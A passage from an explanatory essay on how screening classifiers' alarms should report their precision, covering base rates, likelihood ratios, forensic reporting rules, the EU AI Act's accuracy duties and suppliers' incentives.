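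A ratio is also easier to reuse where true cases are more or less common. If the classifier is moved to an airport where 1 traveller in 1,000 is a true case, "3 in 100" is wrong, but the ratio of 300 may still hold, which would give about 23 in 100.

These arguments are weaker for an operator at a screen. A court hears other evidence, whereas the alarm is often the only reason anyone is looking at this traveller. The operator may not know the base rate, and most people who have both figures combine them badly. "300 times more probable" also sounds close to certainty. The Regulator's verbal scale describes observations with a ratio in the hundreds as "much more probable" under one account than the other. Its top category, "very much more probable", ends at 10,000, and even that ratio would give a traveller in the running example only a 50 per cent chance of being a true case.

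A ratio also depends on the choice of reference class, because it always compares the true case with some alternative. The Regulator warns that using a bare denial ("he did not do it") as the alternative tends to produce the largest ratio. In the earlier example of the suspicious route, the classifier's ratio was 99 when the alternative was all travellers, but only 4 when it was other people on the route.

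For routine screening, then, the better choice is to show the probability first, with the base rate beside it so that a user elsewhere can replace it:

new odds = stated odds × (new base odds / old base odds)

The ratio suits a judge, or an analyst who already has substantial other evidence and a reason, independent of the classifier, to suspect this person.

Either form can lead to double counting. Suppose the operator learns that the flagged traveller has a police file and that, as in the earlier example, 1 in 10 people with a file is a true case. If the file and the score are independent evidence, the chance that the traveller is a true case rises from 3 to 97 per cent. If the score had already taken full account of the file, the chance stays at 3 per cent. The last line of the rewritten alarm is therefore essential to this decision, but few screens have such a line. The Forensic Science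 Regulator also warns against double counting when combining different kinds of forensic evidence, and tells experts not to look at information irrelevant to their task, such as previous convictions. The equivalent for a classifier is to leave police files out of the score if the operator will read them anyway.

### How exact the number should be

For the Regulator, how an expert expresses a ratio depends on the data behind it. With a large and relevant data set, the expert gives two significant figures. With limited data, the expert gives an order of magnitude, such as "between ten and one hundred times". With only personal experience, the expert uses words alone, which nobody may convert into a number, and states that other experts may differ.

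Twelve true alarms are enough to estimate the likelihood ratio only to an order of magnitude. The range of 2 to 8 in 100 corresponds to ratios of roughly 200 to 870, which can be reported as "hundreds". The Regulator thinks a ratio above 1,000 is unlikely for a single observation without a relevant, high-quality data set. In the running example, 95 per cent needs a ratio of about 190,000, and a supplier who claims that much should be able to produce an exceptionally large test.

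Some forensic scientists would be stricter than the Regulator. *What should a forensic practitioner's likelihood ratio be?* rejects ratios based on personal probabilities. It argues that the expert should use data to estimate a true but unknown ratio, and report the estimate with its margin of error. Experts may sometimes need to rely on experience, for instance when no database covers an unusual stain. A software supplier can't justify relying on experience in the same way, because it can run its program on as many test cases as it can find.

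Suppliers who report ratios can also test them. Van Lierop, Ramos and colleagues, in *An overview of log likelihood ratio cost in forensic science*, review the usual measure for automated systems, known as Cllr:

Cllr = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over true cases + average of log₂(1 + LR) over other cases]

LR is the ratio the system reports for each case. A perfect system has a Cllr of 0, and a system that always reports a ratio of 1, meaning no evidence either way, has a Cllr of 1. Cllr penalises confident mistakes heavily, but it gives the group of true cases and the group of other cases equal weight whatever their sizes, so it leaves out the base rate. The classifier with 99 per cent sensitivity and a 1 per cent false positive rate has an excellent Cllr of 0.08, even though 99 in 100 of its alarms in the running example are false.

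### When the base rate is unknown

A supplier who does not know the base rate can show how much it matters. With a ratio of 300, the alarm is right 0.3 per cent of the time if 1 traveller in 100,000 is a true case, 3 per cent if 1 in 10,000 is, and 23 per cent if 1 in 1,000 is. If the operator would take the same action across the whole range, they don't need a better estimate of the base rate.

Otherwise the calculation can run backwards, from the action to the base rate that would justify it:

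base odds needed = odds required for the action / likelihood ratio

In the earlier example, suspending a benefit required a 1 in 3 chance that the claimant was a true case, or odds of 1 to 2. With a ratio of 300, the base odds must be at least 1 to 600. The official therefore only has to judge whether at least about 1 claimant in 600 is a true case, which is easier than naming an exact rate. By the same formula, "95 per cent" would be right only if about 1 traveller in 17 were a true case.

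### Showing a rank, no number, or no alarm

Some alarms are better reported with a rank than a probability. If staff can check only 50 people a day, they can start with the highest scores, and the order can be sound even when nobody knows the probabilities. The label should read "12th of today's 1,000 alarms" rather than "99th percentile", which looks like a 99 per cent chance. But a rank cannot show whether even the top-ranked person is worth checking.

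An operator who must respond to every alarm in the same way may not need a number. If the rule is to check the traveller's passport, the screen can show "check passport". The manager who wrote the rule still needs to know the alarm's precision to decide whether the checks are worthwhile.

The supplier or agency should withhold an alarm when it cannot show that such alarms are right often enough to justify even the mildest response available. A bank that can respond with a phone call needs only a small share of its alarms to be right, but an agency whose only response is an armed stop should withhold far more. The Forensic Science Regulator allows experts to decline to give an opinion, and advises that "apologetic silence is preferable to giving misleading answers". Some of the withheld alarms may be true. An agency can limit this loss by running the classifier for some months without issuing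 its alarms, and checking a sample of them by discreet means, such as records it already holds. It can then use the results to decide whether to switch the alarms on or give them up.

### What existing rules would make a supplier disclose

None of the main existing rules clearly requires a supplier to state precision at the base rate its customer will face, though some come close.

ICD 203, the directive described earlier from ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, separates likelihood from confidence. In the rewritten alarm, the likelihood is 3 in 100, and the confidence depends on the 400 checks behind it. Under the directive, analysts must also state any assumption that a judgement depends on and explain what follows if that assumption is wrong. A base rate is such an assumption, so an analyst who turns an alarm into a judgement about a person should state it.

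But the directive applies to intelligence agencies, not their suppliers, and it excludes purely law enforcement information. It does not require agencies to state how often similar judgements proved true. Its vocabulary is also too coarse for rare events. The lowest term, "almost no chance", covers 1 to 5 per cent, which includes the flagged traveller, but no term covers an ordinary traveller's 0.01 per cent. The vocabulary therefore cannot show that the alarm raised the probability 300-fold.

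A confidence level can't replace a measured range. According to the US National Intelligence University, analysts appeared to default to "moderate" confidence in most products, and senior readers were confused when one sentence gave both likelihood and confidence. In 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency tried giving probability as a percentage and confidence in the sources as a letter, but dropped the experiment. A range such as "between 2 and 8 in 100" conveys part of what such a letter would, and readers don't have to look up what it means.

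The forensic rules would require a supplier to disclose the data behind a ratio and the alternative used in the comparison, which are the parts of the claim an operator is least able to work out alone. They would not produce a precision figure, because they deliberately leave the base rate to the court.

In medicine, the *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) sets out a 27-item checklist for studies of prediction models. Researchers who follow it report the dates of their data, the number of people with and without the outcome, the reasons for any threshold, and margins of error for the results. They also report whether they rebalanced the data and, if so, whether they recalibrated the model afterwards. This would reveal rebalancing without recalibration, the main mechanical cause of inflated scores. A reader with all this could often work out the precision. However,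 the checklist does not prescribe which performance measures to use, so a study that gives only the area under the ROC curve could still comply. Collins and colleagues stress that it is a minimum standard for reporting and not a test of quality. It does not apply to a company selling software to the police.

The EU's AI Act will legally bind such companies. The European Commission's *Article 13* page requires the instructions for a high-risk system to state its level of accuracy, "including its metrics", and any foreseeable circumstances that may affect that accuracy. The Commission's *Article 15* page repeats the duty to declare accuracy but names no metric. Suppose a supplier tests the classifier on 1,000 true cases and 1,000 other people. With 99 per cent sensitivity and a 1 per cent false positive rate, it raises 990 true alarms and 10 false ones, so the supplier can truthfully declare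 a precision of 99 per cent. When only 1 person in 10,000 is a true case, the same classifier's precision is about 1 per cent.

Article 13, read strictly, would cover this, because a lower base rate is a foreseeable circumstance that affects precision. But if the supplier declares the area under the ROC curve instead of precision, a lower base rate does not change the declared figure, so the supplier may have no duty to warn about it. The customer would then have to rely on a vaguer requirement in the same article, that the supplier provide information to help users interpret the output.

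A non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), leaves the choice of metric to suppliers. In its worked example, the supplier of a system that detects false reports declares the area under the ROC curve and adds a table of true alarms, false alarms and misses from its tests. A customer who knows the base rate can calculate precision from that table, but the guide does not recommend that the supplier do so. An annex does recommend precision-recall curves for unbalanced data. In another example, the guide derives a confidence value from how far several models agree, which is another meaning of "confidence".

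Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, suppliers must enable human overseers to interpret the output correctly and to stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much. Overseers can't interpret "95 per cent" correctly without knowing what it measures and how often such alarms are right. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum work where they consider it disproportionate. Even where the rule applies, two people comparing the same two photographs may make the same mistake.

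These duties do not apply yet. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* gives the postponed start dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as biometric identification, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes are exempt.

A technical standard could still fill the gap. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the Commission has asked the European standards bodies for a standard on accuracy, and that suppliers who follow such a standard can be presumed to comply with the law. According to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* page, the German standards institute opened its project on the accuracy part only in August 2026. The draft covers every sector, and CERRE's *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act* (2025) warns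 that it is inherently difficult to find criteria that are both general and useful across such different systems. That is a good argument against a single minimum precision, but the standard could avoid the difficulty by requiring disclosure instead. A supplier of any alarm system can state its sensitivity and false positive rate at the recommended threshold, with margins of error, and the precision these imply at several base rates. The customer knows its own population better and should supply the actual base rate, then replace the calculated precision with a measured one after some months of use.

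### Secrecy, sales and careless reviewers

Security agencies object that such figures would help the people they are looking for. Wernick and colleagues note that European law allows the accuracy of air passenger screening to remain secret. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a smuggler could use a table of miss rates by route to choose a route. But knowing that overall precision is 3 per cent would not help anyone avoid an alarm, and London's police publish their false alarms without any obvious harm to their searches. The need for secrecy from the public also does not justify withholding the figures from the officer or commander who acts on the alarm, or from a cleared auditor. Just Security argued that outsiders could not tell how much weight American commanders gave to data analysis when they chose whom to strike. It would be worse if the commanders themselves lacked the figures they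 needed to judge how far to trust that analysis.

Suppliers have a commercial reason not to report precision. A company that advertises "3 in 100 alarms are true" will lose sales to a rival that advertises "99 per cent accurate", even if the two products are identical. One honest company cannot change this, but a buyer can by testing every bidder on the same cases and calculating precision at the buyer's own base rate. The contract should also set a minimum sensitivity, because a supplier judged on precision alone could raise the threshold until the system flagged only the most obvious cases.

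The fear that stating a low precision will make reviewers careless is better founded. People miss more true cases when those cases are rare, and the hospital nurses responded more slowly after many needless alarms, though none of the experiments described earlier tested this fear directly. But reviewers who check alarms every day will discover the low precision anyway, so hiding it mainly misleads newcomers and people who see few alarms, such as a police officer called to the scene. These people are the most likely to treat an innocent person as guilty.

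An agency can reduce the risk by also telling reviewers how many true cases they can find by checking alarms carefully. If 3 in 100 alarms are true, a team that properly checks 1,000 will find about 30 true cases that it would miss by dismissing them all unchecked. Supervisors should also recheck a random sample of dismissed alarms. If reviewers begin to overlook a third of the true cases, the recorded precision will fall from 3 to 2 per cent, and seeing the lower figure on the screen may make them even more careless.
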